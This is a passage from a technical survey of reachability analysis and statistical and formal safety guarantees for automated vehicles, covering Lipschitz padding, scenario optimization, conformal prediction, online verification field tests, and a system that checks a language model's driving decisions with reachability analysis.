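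A single L for the whole starting set and horizon can be far too large for some trajectories. *Automatic Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures* (Fan, 2016) instead uses a discrepancy function, which bounds the distance between two trajectories at each moment, given how far apart they started. The algorithm simulates one trajectory and enlarges it at each moment by this bound, producing a tube that contains every trajectory from the surrounding neighbourhood of starting states. If the tube avoids the unsafe set, the whole neighbourhood is safe. If it overlaps the unsafe set but the algorithm finds no actual violation, the algorithm tries again with smaller neighbourhoods.

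Fan's algorithms find such a bound automatically by enclosing all the values that the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the system's rates of change, can take in the region around the trajectory. If the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 never exceeds c, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^{ct} in time t.

The result depends on the coordinates. Suppose a lane-keeping controller gives a car a sideways acceleration of −2y − 2v, where y is its offset from the lane centre and v is its sideways speed. Every deviation eventually dies out, but c is about 0.12 because some neighbouring trajectories move apart at first. After three seconds, the bound on the distance between them is 42% larger than their initial distance. If the algorithm measures distance in y and y + v instead, c is −1. Converted back to the original coordinates, the distance after three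 seconds is at most 13% of its initial value. One of Fan's two algorithms searches for coordinates that give a tighter bound. The other keeps the original coordinates, which makes it faster but less accurate.

Sensitivity analysis, a related method, predicts where neighbouring trajectories end from the derivative of the end state with respect to the starting state. Fan warns that this may be unsound for nonlinear systems because it ignores higher-order terms. For the car with an unknown heading, the derivative of the forward distance with respect to heading is zero when the car drives straight ahead, so the method would predict that a small change of heading does not affect the forward distance. In fact, a heading of 0.3 radians shortens it by 45 cm.

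Sampling cannot realistically cover every possible sequence of inputs when a driver can change acceleration at any moment. *Sampling-Based Approximation Algorithms for Reachability Analysis with Provable Guarantees* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2018) samples only the starting states and uses reachability analysis to account for the inputs. Its algorithm keeps adding starting states that are at least δ from all those already selected, until no more fit. Every possible starting state is then within δ of a selected one. For each selected state, the algorithm computes the set reachable under all allowed inputs, and it returns the union of these sets.

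This works well for the car ahead. Suppose its position is known to within 1 m and its speed to within 1 m/s. For each exact starting state, the reachable set after two seconds is the same leaf shape. Changing the starting state shifts the leaf by at most 2.41 times the distance between the two states. With a 10 × 10 grid of starting states, every possible starting state is within 0.14 of a grid point. Padding each of the 100 leaves by 2.41 × 0.14 = 0.34 gives positions from 20.96 to 59.04 m, only 4 cm too far at each end.

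Liebenwein and colleagues want an inner approximation for checking whether a manoeuvre is feasible, so they do not pad the sets in their algorithm. They guarantee that the approximation contains a chosen fraction of the true set's volume. Even 99% would not be enough for collision checking, since the missing 1% could include a collision. But one step of their proof shows that padding by δ times the relevant Lipschitz constant would enclose the whole true set.

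The algorithm was tested on a simple steerable vehicle whose exact reachable set is known. When the starting states formed an irregular shape, such as a dumbbell or a lollipop, the states it selected gave much better coverage than uniform random sampling. The number of states needed still grows exponentially with the state dimension.

### The price of certainty

Engineers often test a sampled set on new simulations to show that its violation probability ε is small. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) conclude that padding could turn such a bound into certainty, but that its drawbacks would usually outweigh this benefit.

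Let h(x) measure how far a run with uncertain quantities x ends beyond the edge of the estimated set, so that h is positive only if the run ends outside. Suppose x is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, h has Lipschitz constant L, and the chance that h is positive is at most ε. How large can h get?

The worst case is a cone, h(x) = a − L‖x‖, whose peak has height a. It is positive only within a distance a/L of the centre, and this small ball fills a fraction (a/L)^d of the large one. Setting the fraction equal to ε gives

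a = Lε^(1/d).

A small ε keeps the peak low in one dimension, but not necessarily in many dimensions, where a fairly wide ball has almost no volume and can therefore contain a high peak. The table shows the peak for ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Uncertain quantities (d) | Possible overshoot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001L |
| 2 | 0.001L |
| 4 | 0.03L |
| 6 | 0.1L |
| 20 | 0.5L |

If the car's final position can shift by up to 5 m between the centre of the ball and its edge, L may be 5 m. If there are also six uncertain quantities and only one run in a million leaves the sampled set, the set could still be half a metre too small.

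To be certain that the overshoot is at most γ, the engineer must show that ε is at most (γ/L)^d. If no test run leaves the set, the bound on ε is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so the engineer needs on the order of (L/γ)^d tests. With six uncertain quantities (d = 6), that is about a million tests for γ = 0.1L and a trillion for γ = 0.01L.

Choosing the test points more cleverly doesn't avoid this. Dietrich and colleagues cite a known result from optimization that any method needs on the order of (L/γ)^d evaluations to find a function's maximum to within γ, if it can only evaluate the function at chosen points and uses no other information about it except L. Evenly spaced points achieve this rate, and they also remove the risk β of an unlucky draw. Padding a randomly tested set to remove only ε therefore takes about as many evaluations as removing both ε and β.

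The engineer also has to know L, which the original test did not require. Dietrich and colleagues point out that such information is often enough to compute an ordinary outer approximation. They argue that if a sampled guarantee is acceptable, making it certain is rarely worth the effort.

Their bound is for the worst function with a given L, and a particular car may behave much better. The bound is also not very restrictive when there are few uncertain quantities, as the 50 points around the square show. But when there are many, it rules out any general shortcut that relies on L alone.

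### Knowing more than a Lipschitz constant

Knowing properties of a system other than monotonicity can also reduce the number of runs needed. In *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, Lew and colleagues use the vector p described earlier to find the extreme runs of systems that need not be monotone. Only the initial direction of p matters, so its possible starting values form the surface of a sphere. For n state variables, this surface has n − 1 dimensions, however often the disturbance can change.

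All these directions together would give the exact hull, but a computer can simulate only some of them. If every direction is within a distance δ of a simulated one, the error is at most

½(L + H)δ²,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the function from the initial direction to the end state, and H is that of its derivative. Reducing this bound to a hundredth requires directions that are ten times as close together. That takes about 100 times as many for three state variables and 100,000 times as many for six. With a bound that shrinks only in proportion to the spacing, as in ordinary Lipschitz covering, the same improvement over a six-dimensional starting set would take a trillion times as many samples.

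The hull of finitely many trajectories is still an inner approximation of the exact hull, so the engineer has to pad it by the error bound. Lew and colleagues did this in a controller for a simulated spacecraft that had to keep three rotation speeds within limits. The controller used 50 directions and replanned about 20 times a second. In 100 runs with random disturbances, the spacecraft never exceeded its limits. For the same planned manoeuvre, naive random sampling gave sets that were much too small. A standard method based on linearization and a Lipschitz constant gave sets so large that a controller using them would have rejected the plan.

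But Lew and colleagues estimated L and H from 100,000 samples, so they did not prove that the padding was sufficient. The largest sampled value can be lower than the true maximum, which would make the padding too small. The bound also leaves out the error from numerical integration.

Other approximations are conservative because they enlarge the computed set. If the allowed disturbances form a box, the engineer can replace it with a slightly larger rounded shape. If the reachable set is nonconvex, its convex hull also includes states that the vehicle cannot reach. Lew and colleagues suggest reducing this excess by dividing the sphere into regions and computing a separate hull for each.

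## What does a statistical guarantee promise?

Padding is certain to work only if the engineer knows a valid Lipschitz constant and can collect enough samples. Many engineers accept a probabilistic guarantee instead, which requires only a source of trajectories, such as a simulator.

The guarantee involves two probabilities. The violation probability ε is an upper bound on the fraction of new trajectories, drawn from the same distribution as the samples, that leave the estimated set. This bound can fail if the samples happen to include too few extreme trajectories, and the confidence parameter β limits the probability of that failure. Suppose ε is 0.01 and β is 10⁻⁹. If an engineer repeated the whole procedure a billion times with fresh samples, at most about one of the resulting sets would miss more than 1% of new trajectories. Each of the others could still miss up to 1%, however small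 β is.

In *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification*, Devonport and Arcak (2019) define an "ε-accurate" reachable set as the smallest set that captures a new end point with probability 1 − ε, and they describe larger sets as overapproximations of it. Such an overapproximation can still miss reachable states, so it need not be an outer approximation of the true reachable set.

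### Scenario optimization

Scenario optimization fits a set and bounds its violation probability using the same trajectories:

1. Choose a type of shape with p adjustable parameters, such as a box or an ellipsoid.
2. Simulate N trajectories.
3. Find the smallest shape of this type that contains all N end points.
4. Calculate ε from N, p and β.

If the fitting problem is convex, the last step uses the condition

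sum over i from 0 to p − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trajectories out of N. The range of positions of the car ahead has two parameters, its lower and upper ends. For the earlier 10,000 random runs and β = 10⁻⁹, the condition gives an ε of about 0.0024, so at most about one new run in 400 ends outside the sampled range.

For boxes, Devonport and Arcak prove a simpler but looser bound. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, and for each face they mark off an outermost slab of the state space that contains a fraction ε/(2n) of all trajectories. If every slab contains a sample, the fitted box reaches into all of them and misses at most a fraction ε of trajectories. A given slab stays empty with probability (1 − ε/2n)^N, so (2n/ε) ln(2n/β) trajectories are enough. They applied this bound to a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up, with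 six state variables and twelve uncertain parameters. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the bound requires 7,554 trajectories, while the convex condition requires only about 1,140.

That condition does not cover nonconvex shapes. For these, the wait-and-judge method first fits the set and then counts the trajectories whose removal would change it. The fewer such trajectories there are, the smaller ε is. To find them, the method has to remove each trajectory in turn and solve the fitting problem again.

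### The holdout test

The holdout method uses separate trajectories for fitting and testing:

1. Fit a set by any method and fix it.
2. Simulate N fresh trajectories.
3. Count the number k that leave the set.
4. Take as ε the largest violation probability at which k or fewer escapes would still have a chance of at least β.

When no trajectory escapes, the last step has a simple answer. Let v be the true violation probability. All N test trajectories stay inside with probability (1 − v)^N, which is at most exp(−vN). If v were greater than ln(1/β)/N, this probability would be less than β. With confidence 1 − β, the engineer can therefore conclude that

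ε ≤ ln(1/β)/N.

For β = 10⁻⁹, ln(1/β) is 20.7, so showing that ε is at most 0.01 takes about 2,100 fresh trajectories. Raising the confidence by lowering β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ only triples N, while lowering ε to a tenth of its value multiplies N by ten.

The formula does not depend on the state dimension, the shape of the set or a Lipschitz constant. For the leg brace, it requires 139 test trajectories in addition to those used for fitting. But the set has to stay fixed. If the engineer enlarges it to include a test trajectory that left it, the set is no longer independent of the test data, and the new set needs a test on new trajectories.

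In 2025, Dietrich and colleagues compared the holdout and wait-and-judge methods on the Duffing oscillator, which has two state variables and can move chaotically, and on a quadrotor with six state variables. They used 3,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁹ throughout.

| System and method | Fitting trajectories | Test trajectories | ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing, holdout | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 10–15 s |
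| Duffing, wait-and-judge | 3,000 | – | 0.035 | 22 min |
| Quadrotor, holdout | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.019 | 35–50 s |
| Quadrotor, wait-and-judge | 3,000 | – | 0.051 | 5.5 h |

The holdout rows show the best of nine ways to divide the trajectories between fitting and testing. Choosing the best afterwards weakens the guarantee only slightly, since the chance that any of the nine bounds is false is at most 9 × 10⁻⁹. Lopsided divisions gave high values of ε. With only ten fitting trajectories, the Duffing set was too small and ε was 0.776. With only ten test trajectories, ε was 0.874, the lowest value possible for a test of that size.

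They also tested a reachable tube for a linear system with two state variables. A tube is harder to get right because a trajectory escapes if it leaves the tube at any moment. Of 1,500 test trajectories, 138 (9.2%) escaped, which gave an ε of 0.144. The test correctly showed that the tube was poor, but the holdout method has no step for improving it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction resizes an existing set to achieve a chosen violation rate α:

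1. Simulate N fresh trajectories.
2. Give each a score, such as how far it ends outside the set, with negative scores for those inside.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in place (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Move the boundary of the set to that score.

With 999 trajectories and a rate of 1%, the engineer takes the 990th score. A new trajectory's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. This argument requires only that the trajectories be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

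The 99% is an average over many possible sets of 999 trajectories. For about 7% of them, the resized reachable set has a violation probability above 1.5%. An engineer who wants a guarantee for the reachable set actually in use has to use a higher score in the ranking. With the highest score, the chance that the violation probability exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^N, as in a holdout test without escapes. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) shows how to derive scenario optimization results from conformal prediction and vice versa.

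In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compared holdout and conformal bounds using the Duffing oscillator. Conformal prediction requires fixing the rate in advance, so to use the number of escapes seen in a test, they had to make the conformal bound hold for every possible number at once, which weakened it. With 1,500 test trajectories, the average bounds were 0.0226 for holdout and 0.0280 for conformal prediction. With 15,000, they were 0.0073 and 0.0084.

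In another experiment, they started from a set that was already more accurate than the 5% target, and conformal prediction shrank it. A collision check that uses the smaller set is less safe than one that uses the original. They recommend conformal prediction for repairing a poor set, and the other two methods for most other purposes.

### What the guarantee leaves out

None of these bounds limits how far outside the set an escaping trajectory can go, as the example of the car ahead showed. More samples may not help much. Liu and colleagues took a star-shaped starting set and applied a flow that stretches sets unevenly, and the distance error levelled off over the range of sample sizes they tried.

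The trajectories that fall outside the set also tend to be the extreme ones. Scenario optimization minimizes the size of the set, and one version discards some of the trajectories that stretch it most. Conformal prediction leaves out those with the highest scores. In traffic, these are likely to be the hardest braking and the widest swerves, which are the most important manoeuvres to include in a collision check.

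The bound also averages over situations. If a pedestrian steps into the road in 5% of the simulated runs, a set with a violation probability of 1% could miss 20% of those runs and none of the others.

A guarantee for a two-second horizon covers only those two seconds, and the risk adds up over a journey. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, show how to remove this time limit. They first compute a set of safe states that the system can never leave under any possible disturbance, then use samples to bound the probability of reaching this set safely within a finite time. Under their assumptions, a system has some chance of staying safe forever only if such a set exists. Besides the samples, the method needs a known model and known limits on the disturbance.

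Finally, the guarantee applies only to trajectories drawn from the same distribution as the samples. In the earlier example of a false "safe" result, only about two random runs in a billion would reveal the crash. If one real driver in 10,000 brakes fully for two seconds, the crash is at least 50,000 times as likely on the road as in the simulation. The plan would still almost certainly pass a holdout test with simulated drivers.

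*Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of safety that a test might establish: safety behind a driver who follows a particular driving model, and safety behind any driver whose acceleration stays within known limits. A statistical guarantee for simulated drivers establishes only the first.

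### Importance sampling

Plain testing spends most of its runs on uneventful traffic. Importance sampling deliberately simulates more of the runs that are likely to fail, and then counts each of them for less. Let μ be the ordinary probability density of a run and ν a density concentrated on suspected failures. The simulator draws a fraction a of its runs from ν and the rest from μ, and gives each run the weight

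w = μ / (aν + (1 − a)μ).

For example, suppose one ordinary run in 1,000 contains emergency braking. If the simulator draws half its runs only from those with emergency braking, about 500 runs in 1,000 contain it instead of one, and each of these gets a weight of about 1/500. The sum of the failing runs' weights, divided by the total number of runs, is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. Because some runs still come from μ, no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − a).

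Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn this estimate into a guarantee. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where z is the estimate and V is the variance of the weighted failures, counting runs that do not fail as zero.

One test of the method used a car that brakes behind another braking car. The starting states were safe if braking reached 8 m/s², but the simulations allowed only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the states led to a collision, all in a small region near the edge of the set. With N simulation runs, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain testing. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, a million runs gave a bound of 0.0138 with importance sampling and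 0.0143 without. The true probability was about 0.0137.

Those failures were not very rare, however. For β = 10⁻⁹, the last term of the bound alone is about 50W/N. A plain test without escapes gives a bound of 20.7/N, so it can certify a very low failure probability with fewer than half as many runs. Importance sampling is more useful when failures occur and the engineer wants to know how often. It also requires the ordinary density μ, so it does not help if the simulator models human driving incorrectly.

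### State-dependent bounds on perception errors

An engineer can also restrict the statistics to the part of the system that has no usable model, such as a neural network that processes camera images. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, do this in three steps:

1. Divide the state space into regions and give each region a share of the total allowed failure rate.
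2. Score each recorded trajectory by its largest perception error in a region, and use conformal prediction to bound that error.
3. Pass the bounds to a set propagation tool, which encloses every motion consistent with them.

The resulting tube contains the entire length of a new trajectory with a probability of at least 95%. This partly solves the problem of dangerous escapes, because as long as the perception errors stay within their bounds, no trajectory can leave the tube, even one that random simulation would almost never produce.

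The regions matter because errors vary from place to place. For a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car guided by lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, most of the error arose near a corner of the track. The best version of the method proved that the car stays at least about 21 cm from the walls over five seconds, compared with 20 cm for bounds that varied with time instead of place. The gain was larger for Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The total width of the computed sets over 90 steps fell from 5.51 to 4.36.

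However, the Mountain Car verification took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based bounds, and verifying the racing car took about 200 hours with either method. A car cannot repeat such a calculation while it drives. The 95% guarantee also allows up to one trajectory in 20 to violate the error bounds.

### When other drivers change their behaviour

A guarantee can still hold in a weaker form after the distribution shifts. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If real and simulated traffic differ by at most ρ in this distance, the violation probability rises by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this rule for conformal guarantees in a different application. With a ρ of 0.05, a guaranteed bound ε of 0.01 becomes 0.06. A very small ε is of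 little use unless the engineer can show that ρ is also very small.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for the shift using weights like those in importance sampling. But *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points out that this requires knowing how much more or less likely each trajectory has become. *When Environments Shift* (2026) instead uses a robust form of conformal prediction for planning when traffic density, visibility or social norms differ from those in the calibration data.

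The ego vehicle can cause a distribution shift itself. If it leaves a wider gap, other drivers may move into it, and their behaviour no longer matches the data behind the guarantee. Replanning with new data then changes their behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this by updating the plan in stages, with an allowance for the shift at each stage. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three road users, its method raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods.

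*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds after each update to the plan. Suppose that, with confidence 1 − β, a new score, such as a prediction error, is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε. If changing the plan can raise the score of any given run by at most M, the same guarantee holds for the new plan with a bound of q + M. For example, suppose another car stays within 1 m of its predicted position in 99% of runs. If the new plan can increase the prediction error by at most 0.3 m, the car will stay within 1.3 m in at least 99% of runs. The paper treats each whole mission as one sample because robots in the same mission influence one another.

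M is hard to find. Cherenson and Panagou derive it from the equations that govern a team of cooperating robots. There are no such equations for human drivers, so the engineer has to assume a limit on how strongly they react.

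## Can a car be verified conservatively while it drives?

In the ARCH-COMP traffic scenario, even the fastest tool needed half a minute to verify one planned trajectory. A moving car has to decide within a fraction of a second, and proofs computed in advance could not cover every situation it will meet. Online verification therefore repeats a smaller conservative check throughout the drive, which uses simple models of other road users and looks only a few seconds ahead.

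### One planning cycle

The car works with two kinds of plan. A conventional planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The verifier takes the first part of this proposal, called the intended trajectory, and requires a fail-safe trajectory at the end of it. This is an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill on the hard shoulder. One cycle then runs as follows:

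1. The sensors measure the positions and speeds of the other road users, with known bounds on the errors.
2. For each road user and each short time interval, the verifier computes an occupancy set, which contains every point that the road user could lawfully cover in that interval.
3. The planner proposes an intended trajectory and a fail-safe trajectory that follows it.
4. The verifier encloses all the space that the ego vehicle might cover on both, including its deviation from the plan.
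5. If this space never overlaps an occupancy set, the car adopts the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the old one.

Checking whole time intervals misses no collision, but a long interval can cause a false alarm, since two cars may pass through the same spot at different times within it. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, start with intervals of half a second and halve any interval that shows an overlap. They also make each new plan branch off the old one at a point the car will reach only after the check has finished.

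In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff sketch a proof by induction that this policy keeps the car safe. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle, it either adopts a verified plan or keeps the previous one, including its fail-safe part. The previous plan remains valid because its occupancy sets covered everything other road users could lawfully have done in the meantime. The car therefore still has a safe plan if the planner fails or verification finishes too late.

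To account for the ego vehicle's deviation from its planned path, Althoff and Dolan's *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* uses set propagation to compute a reachable set for the car and its steering controller along each planned trajectory. The paper rejects the simplest solution, a fixed margin around the car, because the deviation varies so much. It can exceed a metre in a hard swerve but is far smaller when the car drives slowly past parked vehicles. A margin wide enough for the swerve would keep the car out of most narrow gaps.

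### How traffic rules shrink the occupancy sets

Suppose the car ahead, again driving at 20 m/s, can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, not only along its lane. After two seconds, it must be within 16 m of the point it would have reached at constant velocity, in a circle 32 m across. On most roads, this circle would also cover the oncoming lanes and the pavement.

Althoff and Magdici shrink the set by assuming that other vehicles do not leave the road or drive backwards, change lanes only where this is legal, and stop accelerating at a chosen speed somewhat above the limit. The table applies two of these assumptions to the car ahead, treated as a point in a lane 3.5 m wide.

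| Assumptions | Distance along the lane after 2 s | Area of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration limit only | 24 to 56 m | 804 m² |
| No lane change | 24 to 56 m | about 112 m² |
| No lane change, and no acceleration above 24 m/s | 24 to 47 m | about 80 m² |

Althoff and Magdici compute one reachable set from the acceleration limit and another from the speed and engine limits along the lane, then intersect both with the road. Each set contains every lawful movement, so their intersection does too. They compute separate sets because a single model that included all the rules would have to switch between different equations of motion, and its reachable set would take too long to compute.

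A conservative prediction must also allow for drivers who cut corners. On a right-angled bend with a radius of 20 m at the centre of the lane, the centre line is 31.4 m long and the inner edge is 28.7 m long. A prediction based on the centre line could therefore place the front of the set 2.7 m too far back. Althoff and Magdici measure along the inner edge and prove that no path through the bend is shorter.

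Leaving a rule out of the model only enlarges the reachable set, so missing rules make the car more cautious, not less safe.

Althoff and Magdici tested the prediction on recordings of 1,074 vehicles on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. With an acceleration limit of 10 m/s² and a horizon of two seconds, no vehicle left its predicted set. But the recordings cover only 45 minutes on one 600 m stretch of road, and may contain no driver who came near that limit. To check that the sets were not needlessly large, they also searched for extreme manoeuvres with a detailed vehicle model, which got close to the edges of the predicted sets. The search took about ten hours, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the prediction.

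### The latest moment to react

Occupancy sets grow quickly even with these rules. After five seconds, the car ahead could have stopped at 25 m or be 119 m away. If the ego vehicle had to keep its whole comfortable plan clear of such sets, it could hardly ever follow another car.

The car needs only a fail-safe trajectory that is guaranteed to avoid collisions. The invariably safe set contains the collision-free states from which the car can remain free of collisions forever, whatever other road users lawfully do. The time-to-react is the latest moment on the intended trajectory at which the car is still in this set. Pek and Althoff have the car follow the intended trajectory until that moment and then switch to the fail-safe trajectory, so that the safety system intervenes as late as possible.

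They use an inner approximation of the invariably safe set, as any check for an escape must. A state qualifies if the gap to the vehicle ahead is at least one of these two distances:

- to escape by braking: v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + vδ
- to escape by swerving: v(√(2d/a_lat) + δ) − s_b

Here v and v_b are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead, a and a_b are their braking limits, and δ is the ego vehicle's reaction time. d is the sideways distance to the next lane, a_lat is the limit on sideways acceleration, and s_b is how far the vehicle ahead travels under full braking during the swerve. The braking formula assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle.

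Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 80 m ahead. Its reaction time is 0.3 seconds, its acceleration limit is 8 m/s² both longitudinally and laterally, and the next lane is 3.5 m away. The car needs 31 m to stop, including 6 m travelled during the reaction time. Swerving takes 1.24 seconds, including the reaction time, and the car covers about 25 m while doing so. If the intended trajectory keeps a constant speed, the time-to-react is 2.76 seconds when the next lane is free and 2.45 seconds when it is not.

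The ego vehicle needs a gap of only 6 m when it follows a car moving at the same speed with the same brakes, because the two braking distances cancel out. The occupancy set still includes an emergency stop by the car ahead, but the ego vehicle can respond by following its fail-safe trajectory to an emergency stop.

Replanning usually replaces the emergency part of the plan before the car reaches it. If the car ahead has not braked by the next cycle, the new occupancy set starts from that car's current position and speed and excludes most of the possibilities in the old set. In a simulation by Althoff and Magdici, each intended trajectory lasted 0.2 seconds, although the planner looked five seconds ahead. A neighbouring car veered towards the ego vehicle's lane twice. The long-term plan still passed the check the first time but failed it the second, so the ego vehicle followed its fail-safe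 trajectory until a new plan passed.

The guarantee covers only collisions that the ego vehicle would cause. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call this legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff ignore vehicles behind the ego vehicle in its own lane because those vehicles must keep their distance. A collision with a tailgater when the ego vehicle brakes hard therefore does not violate the guarantee.

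### The first drives at Carnegie Mellon

Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested their method on a converted Cadillac SRX at Robot City, a former steel production site in Pittsburgh. In 27 runs at 7.5 m/s, the car moved into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle and then returned to its own. In 14 of the runs, it crossed potholes and loose tarmac. The obstacle and the two oncoming vehicles were simulated so that a failure could not cause a real crash.

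The verifier approved the manoeuvre when the second oncoming vehicle was 110 to 120 m away, but not when it was 85 to 95 m away. In the latter case, the car's previous plan was to stop behind the obstacle.

The verifier took 4.2 seconds on a laptop to enclose the 7.5-second manoeuvre. Almost all of that time went into computing the ego vehicle's deviation, as each occupancy set for the other vehicles took only a few hundredths of a second. This was fast enough to check one manoeuvre while the car drove the previous one. But Althoff and Dolan estimated that a car needs an answer within about 0.1 seconds in an emergency, such as a child stepping into the road. They planned to store a small number of verified evasive manoeuvres for such cases.

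Althoff and Dolan bounded the sensor noise in position and heading by a range of three standard deviations, which contains 99.7% of readings if the noise follows a normal distribution. The proof does not cover the remaining readings, about one in 370.

### The BMW experiments

Pek and Althoff made the check fast enough for emergencies. Their method splits the search for a fail-safe trajectory into two convex optimization problems, one for motion along the lane and one for motion across it. Because the problems are convex, a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. The method first tests whether braking alone avoids every occupancy set, and tries a swerve only if braking is not enough.

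They carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. They describe three scenarios in detail:

- **Stationary vehicle.** A deliberately malicious planner chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, ignoring a foam dummy of a vehicle in the lane. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds and stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. Verification took 13 ms.
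- **Vehicle cutting in.** A simulated car moved into the lane and braked hard. The BMW swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.1 m/s². Verification took 26 ms.
- **Pedestrian.** A foam pedestrian stood at the edge of the lane, and the software simulated its step into the road. The BMW swerved into the next lane at up to 4.8 m/s² and then stopped. Verification took 23 ms.

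These times are more than a hundred times shorter than the 4.2 seconds at Carnegie Mellon, but they are for a smaller task. Pek and Althoff did not compute the ego vehicle's deviation from its plan, which had taken up nearly all of the earlier computing time. A complete check has to cover this deviation, either by enlarging the obstacles or by adding a reachable set for the ego vehicle. Pek and Althoff mention both options but leave them to other work.

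To find out how often the verifier would intervene in normal traffic, they recorded four human-driven trips on a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich on the afternoon of 13 March 2019. They then replayed the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended trajectory. Prediction took 20.1 ms on average and fail-safe planning took 16.1 ms.

In the trip with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed (98.36%). Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand.

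| Cause | Failed checks | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The sensors left too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The solver missed a trajectory that existed | 14 | No |
| A vehicle drove off the map into a parking area | 7 | No |

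The 54 unjustified interventions make up 0.87% of all checks. The average trip lasted 23 minutes, so they would have affected about 12 seconds of it. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%, which means braking at about 2 m/s² at the trips' average speed. Pek and Althoff believe passengers would not have noticed it immediately.

The count depends on how one classifies the 18 cases of high uncertainty. A verifier has to allow for uncertainty, but a passenger would see the car brake for no visible reason. Counting these cases as unjustified raises the share to 1.2%. Right-of-way rules alone could remove up to a third of all interventions, but the verifier would then rely on oncoming drivers to wait before turning across the ego vehicle's path.

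The replay also could not show what happens after an intervention. The human driver carried on as recorded, so no following car had to react to sudden braking.

The drives took place more than seven years ago. In 2020, Pek and colleagues tested the technique on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, with a planner that did not account for other road users. The verifier still let the car execute only safe trajectories. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described below add new kinds of planner and faster calculations, but these were tested in simulation and on recorded traffic, not on a full-size car on the road.

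### Checking a language model's decisions

Large language models can reason about unusual traffic situations, but they sometimes invent facts and have little knowledge of how a car moves. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) lets a language model choose the manoeuvre and uses reachability analysis to decide whether the car may carry it out.

Their system, SanDRA, describes the scene to the model in words. The model returns a ranked list of actions, each combining a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, left or right). SanDRA translates each action into a logical formula. It then computes the states the ego vehicle can reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the occupancy sets. If no such state remains at some point before the horizon, the action is impossible and SanDRA tries the next one. If every action fails or the model's output arrives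 too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

In one example, the user asked the car to drive faster as it approached an intersection at 7.7 m/s. OpenAI's GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The set of possible states shrank and became empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead blocked the way. The second suggestion also failed, and SanDRA accepted the third, which was to slow down and stay in the lane.

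Another test, in a motorway simulator, compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without formal verification. The table gives the range over three traffic settings, with 30 short runs in each. "Most likely" means SanDRA assumed the other vehicles would keep a constant velocity. The distances include only runs without a collision.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Steps under fail-safe control | Distance travelled |
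|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | – | 95–117 m |
| SanDRA, most likely | 73–83% | 6.5–7.3% | 94–114 m |
| SanDRA, most likely, with traffic rules | 97–100% | 25–26% | 68–84 m |
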